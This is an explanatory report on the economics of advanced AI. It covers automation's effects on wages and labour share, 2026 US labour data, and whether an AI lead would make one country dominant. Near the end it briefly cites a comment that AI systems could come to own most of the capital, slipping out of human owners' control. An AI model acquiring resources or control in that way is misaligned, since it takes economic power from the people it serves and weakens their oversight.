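Suppose each worker uses equipment worth $400,000 and produces $100,000 a year. The worker earns $60,000, and the equipment's owner earns $40,000, a return of 10%. An invention then raises α, the owner's share of output, from 0.4 to 0.5. With the same equipment and the old wage, firms would employ only 92 of every 100 workers, so the wage would have to fall for everyone to keep a job.

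| | Before | Just after the invention | After capital has grown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment per worker | $400,000 | $400,000 | $825,000 |
| Output per worker | $100,000 | $114,900 | $164,900 |
| Return on equipment | 10% | 14.4% | 10% |
| Wage | $60,000 | $57,400 | $82,500 |
| Labour share | 60% | 50% | 50% |

Output rises by 15% at first, but the wage falls by 4%, and the owners' income grows by more than the entire increase in output. The higher return then gives them a reason to buy more equipment. If they keep buying until the return is back to 10%, the wage ends up 37% higher than at the start, even though workers receive a smaller share of income.

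Korinek and Stiglitz use the "factor price frontier" to explain why both outcomes are possible. The frontier shows the highest wage that firms can afford at each return on capital. Before the invention, firms that paid 10% on their equipment could afford a wage of $60,000, and firms that paid 14.4% could afford only $47,100. After the invention, they can afford $82,500 and $57,400 respectively. The whole frontier has moved outwards, so the country could make both workers and owners better off. The amount of equipment per worker determines where on the frontier the country ends up.

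In a country that starts with $900,000 of equipment per worker, the same invention would immediately raise the wage by about 4%. Workers there are scarce relative to equipment, so output rises a lot when machines can do more of the work.

### Tasks that machines take over and tasks that people gain

α is a fixed number in the Cobb-Douglas formula, but the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo explain what could change it. They treat production as a list of tasks, each done by either people or machines. In the simplest version of their model, α is the share of tasks that machines do.

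Suppose an economy spends equal amounts on ten tasks, and people do six of them. If a machine takes over one of the six, workers' share of income falls from 60% to 50%, which is called the displacement effect. But the machine also makes output cheaper, so people buy more, and firms need more workers for the other five tasks. This second effect outweighs the first, and the average wage rises, only if output per worker rises by more than 20%.

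A machine that saves little money can be worse for wages than one that saves a lot. If it is only slightly cheaper than the workers it replaces, output barely rises and the average wage falls by almost a sixth.

New tasks can restore workers' share of income. Suppose the machine raises output per worker by 10%, from $100,000 to $110,000, but the wage falls to $55,000. If firms then find a new task that people do better than machines, so that people again do six tasks out of ten, the wage rises to $66,000. In *Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019), such tasks always raise both the demand for labour and its share of income.

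The two economists also used American industry data to estimate how the balance had changed. They attribute slower employment growth in the three decades before 2019 to faster displacement of workers (especially in manufacturing), fewer new tasks and slower productivity growth. They infer these changes rather than observing tasks directly, so other causes may account for part of what they find. Korinek and Stiglitz, for example, blame much of the fall in American workers' share of income on weaker unions, changes in labour law and globalisation.

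### Why industrialisation kept creating work

Industrial machines could do only a narrow range of tasks. A power loom could weave, but people had to repair it, buy the cotton and find customers for the cloth. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) models every machine as needing instructions from either a person or AI. Until recently, those instructions had to come from people, so a country that built more machines also needed more human attention.

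Workers were also much harder to add than machines. An economy could keep building factories, but raising a child took so long that economists could treat the supply of labour as fixed. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) write that over the last two centuries production needed both capital and labour, and labour was scarcer. When only one of two necessary inputs becomes plentiful, the price of the other rises. On Allen's account, British wages rose slowly during Engels' pause partly because capital was still scarce.

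Industrialisation also produced new tasks. Railways needed drivers, signalmen and clerks, and cars needed mechanics and road builders. As families grew richer, they spent more on schooling and medical care, which machines could not provide.

AI can continue this pattern as long as people use it as a tool. Korinek and Stiglitz compare this kind of use to microscopes and thermometers, which let people detect what they otherwise could not. If AI reads a scan, the doctor still has to explain the diagnosis to the patient. Software that steers a truck does not replace the driver's whole job, because the driver also loads the truck, fills orders and watches over the vehicle.

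New kinds of jobs may protect workers less than they did in the past. Korinek and Suh argue that a new job is usually a new combination of old abilities. Their example is prompt engineering, which means writing instructions for AI systems. Prompt engineers decide what result they want, describe it, read the answer and judge whether to try again, all of which people did long before AI existed. A machine that has each of these abilities can do the new job as soon as the job appears. New tasks raise wages only if they include work that machines still do badly or expensively.

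### The most a worker can earn

Suppose a robot can do everything an electrician does. The electrician earns $60,000 a year, while the robot costs $150,000 a year, including electricity and repairs. The robot's cost then falls by 30% a year.

| Year | Cost of the robot's work | Most an employer would pay the electrician |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $150,000 | $60,000 |
| 1 | $105,000 | $60,000 |
| 2 | $73,500 | $60,000 |
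| 3 | $51,500 | $51,500 |
| 4 | $36,000 | $36,000 |
| 5 | $25,200 | $25,200 |

For two years the robot doesn't affect the wage, even though its cost halves. From the third year, the wage falls as fast as the robot's cost. A steady fall in the price of machines can therefore make pay fall suddenly, and this can't be predicted from the stable wages beforehand.

The last row may overstate the electrician's loss. If robots also make food, houses and clothes cheaper, $25,200 will buy more than it used to. Whether real wages fall depends on whether the cost of replacing workers falls more than the prices of what workers buy.

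*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) models an economy in which AI can do every job if it has enough computing power. A worker's value to an employer then equals the value of what the replacement computing power could produce elsewhere. If the job takes 1,000 units of computing power, and each unit could produce $20 of goods in another use, the worker is worth $20,000. Wages don't fall to zero, because computing power always has other valuable uses.

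But wages no longer follow output. Suppose the country's workers together can do as much work as 100 units of computing power, and each unit produces $1 million a year.

| Computing power in machines | National output | Workers' total pay | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 units | $200 million | $100 million | 50% |
| 900 units | $1 billion | $100 million | 10% |
| 9,900 units | $10 billion | $100 million | 1% |

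Output grows fiftyfold, but workers' pay does not change. Under the Cobb-Douglas formula with a fixed α, their pay would also have grown fiftyfold. It doesn't here because the machines can now produce without human labour, which adds only a little to what they produce on their own.

This result assumes that AI can do every job at a finite cost and that computing power keeps growing without limit. Restrepo bases the second assumption on past growth in the world's computing capacity, which rose a thousandfold between 1980 and 2007. A shortage of chips or energy could delay the outcome for a long time.

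### Automation races against investment

To model wages on the way to full automation, Korinek and Suh rank tasks by how much computing power a machine needs to do them. Adding up a spreadsheet needs very little, while walking over rough ground needs a lot, even though people find it easy. As computing becomes cheaper, machines take over tasks that need more of it. The economy still needs every task done, so people earn high wages for the remaining tasks as long as there are too few workers to do them.

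People stop being scarce when automation passes this threshold:

share of tasks that machines can do = capital ÷ (capital + labour)

Capital and labour are measured so that one unit of either can do the same amount of work. If an economy has as many units of capital as of labour, the threshold is 50% of tasks automated. If it has ten times as many, the threshold is 91%. Beyond the threshold, some people have to compete with machines for the same tasks, so everyone's wage equals the cost of using a machine to do the same work.

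Wages start to fall before that point. In one example with ten times as much capital as labour, wages rise until machines can do about 83% of tasks, then fall by about 85% by the time machines can do 91%. Automation could therefore raise a country's wages rapidly for years, and lead people there to conclude that it is good for workers, shortly before wages collapse.

Korinek and Suh simulate four futures. All four start with machines doing 61% of tasks and workers receiving 66% of income.

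| Scenario | Automation | Output | Wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of the remaining human tasks a year | Grows 2% a year | Grow almost as fast as output |
| Full automation in 20 years | Machines can do every task by year 20 | Growth reaches 18% a year | Rise slightly, then collapse before year 20 |
| Full automation in 5 years | Machines can do every task by year 5 | Reaches fast growth sooner | Collapse after about 3 years |
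| Burst of automation | Many tasks quickly, but some stay human | Grows faster at first | Collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

On these assumptions, the wage after a collapse is about 64% below its starting level. Wages also collapse in the fourth scenario, even though machines never do everything, because machines take over tasks faster than the economy can build the capital that would make the remaining workers scarce. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), a shorter account of the same simulations, describes this as a race between automation, which tends to pull wages down, and investment, which pushes them up.

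Korinek and Suh also derive formulas for long-run wage growth if some tasks are never automated. The table shows the results for the values they use in their simulations.

| Remaining human tasks automated each year | Long-run wage growth per year |
|---|---|
| 1% | 2% |
| 5% | 10% |
| 9% | 18% |
| 15% | 6% |
| More than 18% | None, after a collapse |

Faster automation is good for workers until the rate reaches 9% a year, because there is enough capital to make use of it. Above that rate, workers crowd into the remaining tasks faster than new capital can raise their value, and above 18% they never catch up.

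The exact rates mean little because they depend on the assumption that, once machines can do everything, a machine produces output worth 50% of its own value every year, which lets the economy build more machines very quickly. If the figure were 30%, the critical rate would fall from 18% to 8%. The simulations also assume that every worker can do every task and change jobs at once, so they probably make the transition look easier than it would be. The more reliable result is that wages depend on the speed of automation as well as on how far it eventually goes.

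### Could human work stay valuable?

Workers would gain a lot if a few essential tasks still required people. In the earlier bottleneck example, AI does 90% of the work at no cost and output rises tenfold. Human labour is then the only scarce input, so wages also rise about tenfold.

This requires that machines cannot do the essential task at a reasonable cost. Restrepo argues that such bottlenecks would not last if AI could in principle do every job, because the more a bottleneck held back the economy, the more computing power it would be worth using to remove it. People would keep only tasks that growth did not depend on, perhaps in crafts, hospitality or literature, and their pay could not exceed the cost of automating those tasks.

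It also requires that most people can do the essential task. Korinek and Suh find that if people differ in skill, a shrinking group of highly skilled workers could earn more and more while everyone else earned no more than a machine doing the same work would cost. The average wage could then rise while the typical worker became poorer.

Some customers may prefer to be served by a person. Suppose an economy produces $100 and workers receive $60. Automation then raises output to $1,000, and people do only the jobs that customers want a human to do. If customers spend 6% of their income on these services, workers still receive $60. At 20% they receive $200, and at 3% they receive $30.

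So the preference has to be strong enough to attract a reasonable share of spending, and it has to last as machines improve. Korinek and Suh mention priests, judges and lawmakers as jobs that people might keep for themselves. But human judges might become hard to defend if AI judges proved much fairer, and people might be unable to tell a very good robot priest from a human one. Restrepo asks whether patients would insist on a human therapist if an AI were always available, had perfect knowledge of them and never got tired. Some would, but it is hard to say how much extra they would pay.

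A government could also reserve some tasks for people. In Korinek and Suh's 20-year scenario, slowing automation from year 14 keeps wages growing instead of collapsing. The country gives up little output at first, but eventually gives up almost all of the output it could have had.

The reply with the best historical support is that capital grows in the long run. In the earlier example, an invention cut the wage from $60,000 to $57,400, and further investment raised it to $82,500. Korinek and Stiglitz show that workers always gain in the long run if production still needs labour, the return on capital falls back to its old level, and no third input is scarce enough to absorb the gains.

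Advanced AI could violate all three conditions. If machines can replace workers completely, adding more machines does not make workers scarcer. If land, minerals or energy run short, the owners of those resources collect the benefits instead of workers. Korinek and Suh modified their business-as-usual scenario by adding a fixed input, such as minerals, that receives a tenth of income. Wages then peaked after about 10 years, even though some tasks were always left to humans.

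Restrepo is more optimistic about total pay. He argues that workers could set up a zone without AI and produce as they do today, so an efficient economy must pay them at least what they could earn there. This is true if labour and computing power are the only scarce inputs. But workers in the zone would also need land, buildings and tools, and would have to outbid AI companies for them. In Korinek and Suh's model, full automation raises the yearly rent on equipment from about 16% of its value to 50%, and workers in the zone would then earn no more than workers outside it. Restrepo replies that AI would also help to supply more land and energy. In either case, the argument concerns workers' total pay, so any particular worker could still earn less.

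Workers could also gain if AI speeds up research. In Korinek and Suh's model, the wage after a collapse depends directly on technology, which would have to improve 2.8-fold to restore the old wage. If technology improved by 10% a year, this would take about 11 years, and workers would have to get through those years on lower wages. In their version with automated research, wages rise rapidly, but they expect shortages of fixed inputs to slow this growth eventually.

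### What American data showed in 2026

American workers received a smaller share of the country's income in 2026 than at any time on record. In the third quarter, wages and benefits made up 49.6% of gross domestic income, the income from everything the country produces, according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026). If the share for the full year is also below half, 2026 will be the first such year since records began in 1929. The share can fall even when pay rises, if profits grow faster.

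A different measure of labour's share covers businesses outside farming and includes the labour of self-employed people. It was 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*. The earlier figures in the table come from Phillips (2026), *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*, and Crosby (2026), *A new low for American workers*.

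| | Labour share |
|---|---|
| Late 1960 | 66.2% |
| Early 2000 | 63.9% |
| Most of the period since 2010 | 54–57% |
| Early 2026 | 53.7% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 52.8% |

If workers still received 63.9% of today's output, their average pay would be about 21% higher. Their share has fallen by 11 percentage points since 2000, but in the 2010s it was usually already down by 7 to 10 points, long before companies began to use AI systems such as ChatGPT. AI can therefore explain at most a small part of the long decline. The drop of 0.9 points in one quarter of 2026 is large, but profits vary so much from quarter to quarter that it may not last.

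Productivity has not risen sharply either. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November 2026 that output per hour outside farming was 2.1% higher in the third quarter than a year earlier, a growth rate at the low end of its range over the previous two years.

Job numbers give a stronger reason to suspect AI. *1m+ missing jobs* (Axios, November 2026) describes a report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, which finds that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would predict. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The gap comes from firms hiring fewer people rather than from layoffs. The report names AI as a possible cause, but firms also hired heavily during the pandemic and interest rates rose sharply afterwards, so the pre-pandemic trend may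 be a poor guide to what would have happened without AI.

Even if AI caused the whole shortfall in jobs, it would explain little of the fall in workers' share. At $100,000 each including benefits, the 1.5 million missing jobs would have added $150 billion in pay, or about 0.5% of a $33 trillion economy. Slow productivity growth does not rule out AI as the cause, because the missing jobs are only about 1% of American employment. Replacing all those workers without losing any output would have raised output per worker by only about 1% over several years.

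Studies of individual workers are better at separating AI's effects from those of other causes, and their results differ. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (Marciniak, 2026) summarises two of the most informative. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond followed 5,172 customer-support agents and found that AI assistance helped them solve 15% more problems an hour, with the least experienced agents improving most. Xiang Hui, Oren Reshef and Luofeng Zhou found that freelancers in jobs such as writing and illustration, including those with good records, lost both work and earnings after AI systems that produce text and images came out.

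Neither study can show what happens to wages in general. A company whose agents become 15% more productive can raise their pay, serve more customers or employ fewer agents. Clients who spend less on freelancers may use the savings to pay for other people's work.

Broader studies disagree too. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, cited in Ruan's *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026), found that Danish workers took up chatbots quickly but their earnings and hours hardly changed in the first years. Bonfiglioli and colleagues found that employment did worse in American areas where firms adopted more AI. Albanesi and colleagues found that European occupations more exposed to AI gained jobs, mostly skilled ones, but their data predate ChatGPT. Exposure means only that AI could do some of the work in a job, not that employers are using it to replace people.

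The losses are clearest among freelancers, whose clients can switch to AI from one order to the next. Firms with permanent staff adjust more slowly, and Growiec and colleagues point out that companies often have to reorganise their work before they benefit from a new technology. Small effects on employees in the first few years are therefore weak evidence of how more capable AI would affect their wages.

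## Would leading in AI enrich the leading country?

Leading in AI would probably make a country richer, but by much less than AI is worth to the world, because competition passes much of the gain to users, who can live anywhere. A country could pull far ahead of the rest only if AI made growth extremely fast and other countries could not copy the technology for years.

### How large is the lead?

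The United States has most of the money and computing power for AI, while China installs most of the robots. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field, private investors put $285.9 billion into American AI companies in 2025, 83% of the world total, and $12.4 billion into Chinese ones.

That ratio of 23 to 1 overstates the gap, because the Chinese state also invests heavily. The White House cites an estimate of $56 billion in Chinese public spending on AI in 2025. Including it lowers the ratio to about 4 to 1, without counting any American public spending.

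Computing power is harder to measure. The White House puts the American share of AI computing capacity at about 74% in May 2025, but the underlying data cover only 10–20% of the world's capacity. If they cover 15%, the American capacity in the data is about 11% of the world total. The 74% figure is right only if the United States also has about 74% of the capacity missing from the data.

Other evidence points to a large American lead. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in November 2026 that Huawei's AI data centre in Inner Mongolia had 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, which SpaceX runs in Tennessee. Chinese developers train almost all their models on American hardware. In October 2026 Epoch AI estimated that China was 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to a disruption in chip supply.

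The lead in the models themselves is much smaller. Stanford HAI found that in March 2026 the best American model scored 1,503 points on the Arena leaderboard, which ranks models by people's votes, and the best Chinese model scored 1,449. Under the chess-style formula behind such scores, voters would prefer the American model about 58% of the time. Votes on everyday answers may not reflect larger differences on difficult work, but for many customers the two models are close substitutes.

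China leads the United States in robots. It installed 54% of the world's new industrial robots in 2024, up from 51% a year earlier, while installations fell in the United States and Germany. It also makes close to 30% of the world's manufactured goods by value. Most of the robots installed repeat a few fixed movements, so they are far from advanced AI, but a country that wants AI to do physical work will need factories that can build machines in large numbers.

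Stanford HAI ranks the United States 24th in the share of people who use generative AI, at 28%, compared with 61% in Singapore. If Ding is right that wide use of a technology matters more than inventing it, this ranking is a worse sign for the United States than the narrow lead in models.

### Does the lead earn rents?

The clearest rents are in chips. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, made a net profit of $65.3 billion on revenue of $115.8 billion in one quarter, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (November 2026). That is 56 cents of profit on every dollar of revenue, far more than Nvidia needs to stay in business. It can earn this much because demand for AI chips still exceeds supply.

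At that rate Nvidia earns about $260 billion a year, or 0.8% of American GDP. But some of its customers are American companies, and what they overpay only moves income between Americans, as high car prices did in the 1950s. Nvidia's rivals are also growing. Epoch AI reports that Broadcom shipped twice as much computing power in TPUs, a competing type of AI chip, in the third quarter of 2026 as in the second.

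AI developers could earn rents from a different source, the high cost of entry. The White House cites an estimate that Grok 4, a model released in July 2025, cost about $490 million to train. That is $490 per user with one million users, but $4.90 per user with 100 million. Large firms can therefore undercut small ones, and industries with such costs often end up with only a few sellers.

However, a few sellers are enough for a price war. A company that has trained a model has already spent the training money, so it gains from any customer who pays more than the cost of running the model. If several companies have similar models, each has a reason to cut its price towards that running cost. A company can charge more only if its rivals give up or fall behind.

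AI prices have fallen fast. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given score on a benchmark, a standard test of AI systems, falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, AI work that costs $1 million today would cost about $77,000 in a year and $6,000 in two. The rate is uncertain, however. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates that range from threefold to a thousandfold a year, depending on the test and the level of performance.

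Better chips and software account for part of this fall in prices, so it does not prove that profits are low. But a monopolist would not need to pass on all of its savings, and a company that sold the same model for two years would struggle to keep its price. To keep charging more, it has to keep producing better models. This is expensive because the cost of running the most capable models has been rising 3- to 18-fold a year, according to *The Price of Progress*.

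How much a company can charge for a better model depends on the customer's next best option. Suppose the best model would save a bank $10 million a year, while last year's model would save it $9 million and now costs $100,000. The older model would give the bank a net gain of $8.9 million, so the bank will pay at most $1.1 million for the new one. If only the newest model could do the job, its seller could charge almost the full $10 million.

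For most work, the next best option is nearly as good as the leading model. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the best open models that run on a home computer's graphics card are a year or less behind the most advanced models. The open models are free to download, so their makers earn little from users.

Many of the best free models are Chinese, and American companies have begun to use them. The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (November 2026) describes a congressional report that names Airbnb and DoorDash among these companies. They chose the models for being cheap, easy to customise and effective. When Airbnb uses a Chinese model, an American AI company loses a sale, but another American company and its customers keep the saving.

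The Republicans who wrote the report consider these models a security risk and want to bar them from federal contract work. This ban would protect American AI companies' prices at the expense of American buyers, but it would not stop a bank in Brazil from choosing the cheaper model.

Earlier technologies suggest that users will eventually receive most of the gain. Trammell and Patel's December 2025 essay *Capital in the 22nd Century* points out that most of the growth from railways went to people who bought and sold goods, rather than to the railways' engineers or owners. Stanford HAI estimates that American consumers' surplus from AI, meaning what they would have been willing to pay minus what they paid, was $172 billion a year in early 2026, up 54% from a year earlier.

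Nvidia's profit is larger than that surplus, so suppliers are currently doing very well. But the comparison leaves out foreign users and savings to businesses, and much of the money spent on chips comes from investors who expect AI companies to earn more later. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. If AI companies never earn enough to justify such spending, investors will have subsidised cheap AI for users.

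### Where a dollar of foreign revenue goes

If a German insurer pays an American AI company $1 to process claims that used to cost $3, the insurer or its customers save $2, and that money stays in Germany. The table shows one way the $1 fee could be divided. The amounts are invented, and the table counts the AI company and its American suppliers together.

| Recipient | Cents |
|---|---|
| German government, through a tax on the sale | 2 |
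| Chip factories and other suppliers outside the United States | 20 |
| American workers | 28 |
| US tax authorities, at 20% of profits | 10 |
| American shareholders | 30 |
| Foreign shareholders | 10 |

Of the 98 cents that reach the United States, 20 cents go to foreign suppliers, so American GDP rises by 78 cents. Another 10 cents are profit that belongs to foreigners, so American national income rises by only 68 cents. Germany gains $2.02, about three times as much as the country that leads in AI.

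The result changes if the company records its profits abroad. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) note in *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* that multinational AI companies can move the ownership of their software to affiliates in low-tax countries. If an Irish affiliate reports all 50 cents of profit and pays 15% tax there, American GDP rises by only 28 cents. American shareholders still own three-quarters of the after-tax profit, so national income rises by about 60 cents, or about twice as much as GDP. US tax authorities, however, collect nothing from the profit.

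Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026) explains that American AI investment relies on imported chips and servers, which already offset part of its effect on GDP. A $100 million data centre with $60 million of imported equipment initially adds only $40 million to GDP. Subtracting the $60 million is correct because other countries produced the equipment.

But Juniewicz, Carey and colleagues (2026) find in *The Nvidia-sized hole in US GDP statistics* that the figures also miss much of what Americans earn by designing chips. Suppose a Taiwanese factory makes a chip for $5,000 and Nvidia sells it to a French company for $30,000. The chip never enters the United States, so trade statistics can miss the $25,000 that pays Nvidia's designers and shareholders. They estimate that this omission lowers measured American growth by about 0.3 percentage points, or roughly $100 billion of output a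 year. Epoch AI estimates that the gap could reach 2 points by 2028. The United States is therefore probably earning more from its lead than GDP shows.

Few Americans receive much of the profit directly. Trammell and Patel report that the wealthiest 1% of American households own 54% of the publicly traded shares that households hold, and the poorer half own 1%. Of the 30 cents that go to American shareholders in the example, about 16 cents would go to the wealthiest 1% and 0.3 cents to the poorer half. Ownership of private companies, including many AI start-ups, is even more concentrated.

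We can also use the example to estimate how much a country could gain by selling AI abroad. American GDP is about $33 trillion, so raising national income by 5% would take $1.65 trillion. If 68 cents of each dollar of revenue became American income, American firms would need $2.4 trillion of foreign AI revenue a year. This is about five times Nvidia's total annualised revenue in late 2026, and close to 3% of the rest of the world's GDP. AI might become that important, but foreign customers would have to keep paying high prices even as cheaper models improved every year.

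### Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?

The calculations so far treat AI as a valuable product. Advanced AI could have a much larger effect if it let one country grow many times faster than the others. Tom Davidson examines this case in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. He describes his conclusions as speculative and lightly held.

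When two countries grow at the same steady rate, their relative size never changes. Davidson argues that advanced AI could end this pattern, because a country could keep reinvesting its output in more AI and robots without running short of workers. Growth would then speed up as the economy got larger:

growth rate = k × output

output after t years = starting output ÷ (1 − k × starting output × t)

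Here k is a constant that sets how strongly the size of a country's output affects its growth rate. If k is 0.1 and two countries start with outputs of 2 and 1, the larger country initially grows by 20% a year and the smaller one by 10%.

| Years | Larger country | Smaller country | Larger country's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 67% |
| 2.5 | 4 | 1.33 | 75% |
| 4 | 10 | 1.67 | 86% |
| 4.5 | 20 | 1.82 | 92% |

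The larger country pulls further ahead only because it started larger. The formula gives that country infinite output in year 5, so the formula can apply only until energy, materials or something else runs short. Davidson acknowledges that most economists don't expect advanced AI to speed up growth significantly.

A country doesn't need accelerating growth to outgrow the others, as long as it grows much faster than they do. Suppose it produces a quarter of world output, as the United States roughly does, and grows by 20% a year while the rest of the world grows by 3%:

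leader's output ÷ everyone else's = (25 ÷ 75) × (1.20 ÷ 1.03)^years

The ratio reaches 1 after about 7 years, when the leader produces half of world output, and 9 after about 22 years, when it produces nine-tenths. By then its economy is about 51 times its original size. The rest of the world has nearly doubled its output, so it has not become poorer, but it produces only a tenth of the world total.

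These dates depend heavily on the 3%.

| Growth in the rest of the world | Leader reaches half | Leader reaches nine-tenths |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 7 years | 22 years |
| 10% | 13 years | 38 years |
| 15% | 26 years | 77 years |
| 18% | 65 years | 196 years |

### How quickly could others copy it?

If other countries eventually adopt the same technology, the leader's share of world output stops rising. Suppose the rest of the world grows by 3% a year until it catches up technologically, then by 20% a year like the leader. A one-year delay raises the leader's share from 25% to 28%, and a five-year delay raises it to 42%. At these growth rates, the leader needs a head start of more than seven years to produce half of world output. If its output doubled every year, two years would be enough.

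Known gaps between AI models are shorter than that. According to a Microsoft report cited by the White House, seven countries have models among the world's top 200, and the last of them is only 11 months behind the United States. Building the robots, factories and power stations needed to use a model would take longer than copying it, so a country a few months behind in AI could be several years behind in economic growth.

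Davidson thinks the most serious objection to the argument is that other countries could copy the leader's technology. OpenAI's announcement of o1, a model that reasons at length before answering, made it much easier for others to build similar systems. If a company sells access to a model, foreign developers can train their own models on the model's answers, and foreign buyers can take a robot apart to learn how to copy it. The leader's government could ban such sales, but its companies would lose revenue and customers might turn to a rival such as China.

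The leading country may even have to help build foreign industry to make full use of its AI. Most of the world's workers and factories are outside the United States, and someone still has to build the robots that AI designs. Davidson imagines American AI instructing workers in German factories to build robots, which then build more robots in Germany. If several American companies competed to supply the AI, the German factory owners could keep most of the gain.

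A commenter on the LessWrong version of the essay, *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, expects much less copying. The commenter argues that once AI does all the research, no human employees will know the secrets, so nobody could leak them or sell them to spies. Even a small country could then outgrow the world if it had a head start of years, or perhaps months, and nobody attacked or embargoed it. This argument is reasonable for research secrets but weaker for products, because rivals can study the robots and medicines that a country sells abroad.

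Davidson tentatively concludes that the leading country could outgrow the world only through a large, coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. A small group that had seized power might attempt this, or the United States and its allies might do so by extending their existing limits on chip exports to authoritarian countries.

### Trade, energy and materials

A leader that kept its technology to itself would also need to be large to outgrow the rest of the world. In Davidson's accelerating economy, growth depends on the size of the group that trades together. If the United States has 25% of world output and the countries with the other 75% trade freely with one another, those countries grow faster. To outgrow them, a leader must first reach half of world output, alone or with allies. The United States and its allies already produce more than half.

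Davidson thinks the United States could produce more than half of world output on its own, because Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution and a similar rise would take the American share to about 70%. The eightfold rise would have to apply to the ratio of American output to everyone else's, since a 25% share cannot rise eightfold. That ratio would go from 1:3 to 8:3, which is a share of 73%. Maddison's estimates suggest a weaker precedent, with Britain's share roughly tripling between 1700 and 1870. A comparable change would take the United States only to about half of world output.

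Giving up trade would also be costly at first. No country makes every part of an advanced chip, and the United States would have to reproduce the work of ASML, the Dutch company whose machines print the finest circuits. Davidson imagines that a sudden end to trade might cut everyone's output to a third. A fast-growing leader could recover quickly or withdraw from trade gradually, but its citizens would have to accept being poorer for a while in exchange for dominance.

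An alliance could also be unstable. If 51 of 100 equal partners can outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 could later do the same to the remaining 25. Partners who foresee this may refuse to start. Davidson replies that a shared ideology or binding commitments could hold them together.

Other governments would probably resist too. Kranz (2026), in *Tradeable Import Certificates for Strategic Supply Security*, expects that production that needs few workers could move between countries much more easily, and that governments might respond by requiring more of it at home. The European Union already aims to have enough manufacturing capacity by 2030 to meet 40% of its annual need for clean-energy equipment. Such rules make production less efficient, but they would keep factories and skills in countries that might otherwise lose them to the leader.

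Energy supply would limit the leader's growth whatever its trade policy. If the leader's economy grows by 20% a year and the energy it needs per dollar of output falls by 5% a year, its energy use grows by 14% a year. It would need about 2.6 times as much energy as it uses today when it reached half of world output, and 17 times as much when it reached nine-tenths. The United States uses roughly 15% of the world's energy, so 17 times its current use is about two and a half times what the whole world uses today. Robots could build solar farms quickly, but they would have to start with the power stations and transmission lines that exist now.

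Materials have not been a major constraint so far. Trammell and Patel put the share of world income that goes to owners of natural resources at about 5%, with few signs of an increase. But that share comes from an economy in which labour is scarce. If machines multiplied much faster than mines, copper and lithium would become the scarce inputs, and part of the leader's gain would go to the countries that sell them. Trammell and Patel accept that the share would rise eventually, but think this may take a long time.

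Davidson also considers resources beyond the Earth, which receives less than a billionth of the sun's energy. A country that was temporarily ahead could claim most of the solar system's resources and so make its lead permanent. But if each country claimed resources in proportion to its economy, expansion into space would preserve an existing lead without creating one.

### Who would own the machines?

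A country's residents could own most of the world's machines even if those machines were in other countries. Trammell and Patel consider an economy after full automation, when almost all income goes to the owners of capital. A country's income would then depend on how much capital its residents owned at the start, how much they saved and what return they earned.

Suppose a country's residents receive 15% of the world's wages and 40% of its capital income. If wages make up 60% of world income, the country receives 25% of world income. Once all income goes to capital, its share rises to 40%. After that, its share rises only if its residents' capital grows faster than other people's. If theirs grew by 20% a year and everyone else's by 15%, they would own half of the world's capital after about 10 years and 90% after about 61 years.

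Factories now need to be near skilled workers, but Trammell and Patel expect that fully automated ones could go wherever taxes were lowest. If capital earned 5% a year, an investor who put all new money into a low-tax country would need about a decade to have twice as much there as in the high-tax one. At a return of 100%, this would take a year. The leading country's GDP could therefore fall behind even while its residents' income soared, though residents who owned no capital would not gain.

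The economist Brian Albrecht replied the following month in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), objecting that the essay conflates several questions, such as how easily machines replace workers and how fast equipment wears out. The rate of wear matters a great deal for growth. Trammell and Patel themselves cite an estimate that AI chips lose 30% of their value each year. If $100 of such equipment produces $50 a year, $30 of that replaces what has worn out, leaving $20 of net income. Owners who reinvested all $20 could expand their capital by 20% a year, while owners who spent half of it could expand their capital by only 10%. Growth of 20% a year therefore requires both extraordinarily productive machines and owners who reinvest almost everything.

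The blogger thezvi complains in *Dos Capital* that arguments in this debate often rest on key unstated assumptions. One is that today's owners would keep control of their property. A comment under Trammell and Patel's essay argues that AI systems would end up with most of the capital because they would understand new kinds of investment better than people do. In that case, neither the leading country's shareholders nor its workers would receive the gains.

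A single company might also own enough machines to outgrow whole countries. Davidson calculates that $1 trillion of machines that doubled every month would be worth $512 trillion after nine months, more than the roughly $400 trillion of productive capital in the rest of the world. Davidson originally thought this outcome unlikely, expecting machines to take about a year to double soon after advanced AI arrives, but has since called it more plausible.

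### How this compares with 1945

The United States after the Second World War is the nearest modern example of such dominance, and its economy did not grow faster than the rest of the world's. Western Europe and Japan caught up because they already had trained workers who could use American methods as soon as they had the equipment.

If machines could do all the work, an educated workforce would no longer help a country catch up. Countries that were behind would have to build or buy enough machines of their own. The recovery of Europe and Japan is therefore only weak evidence that other countries would catch up today if the United States gained a large lead in advanced AI.

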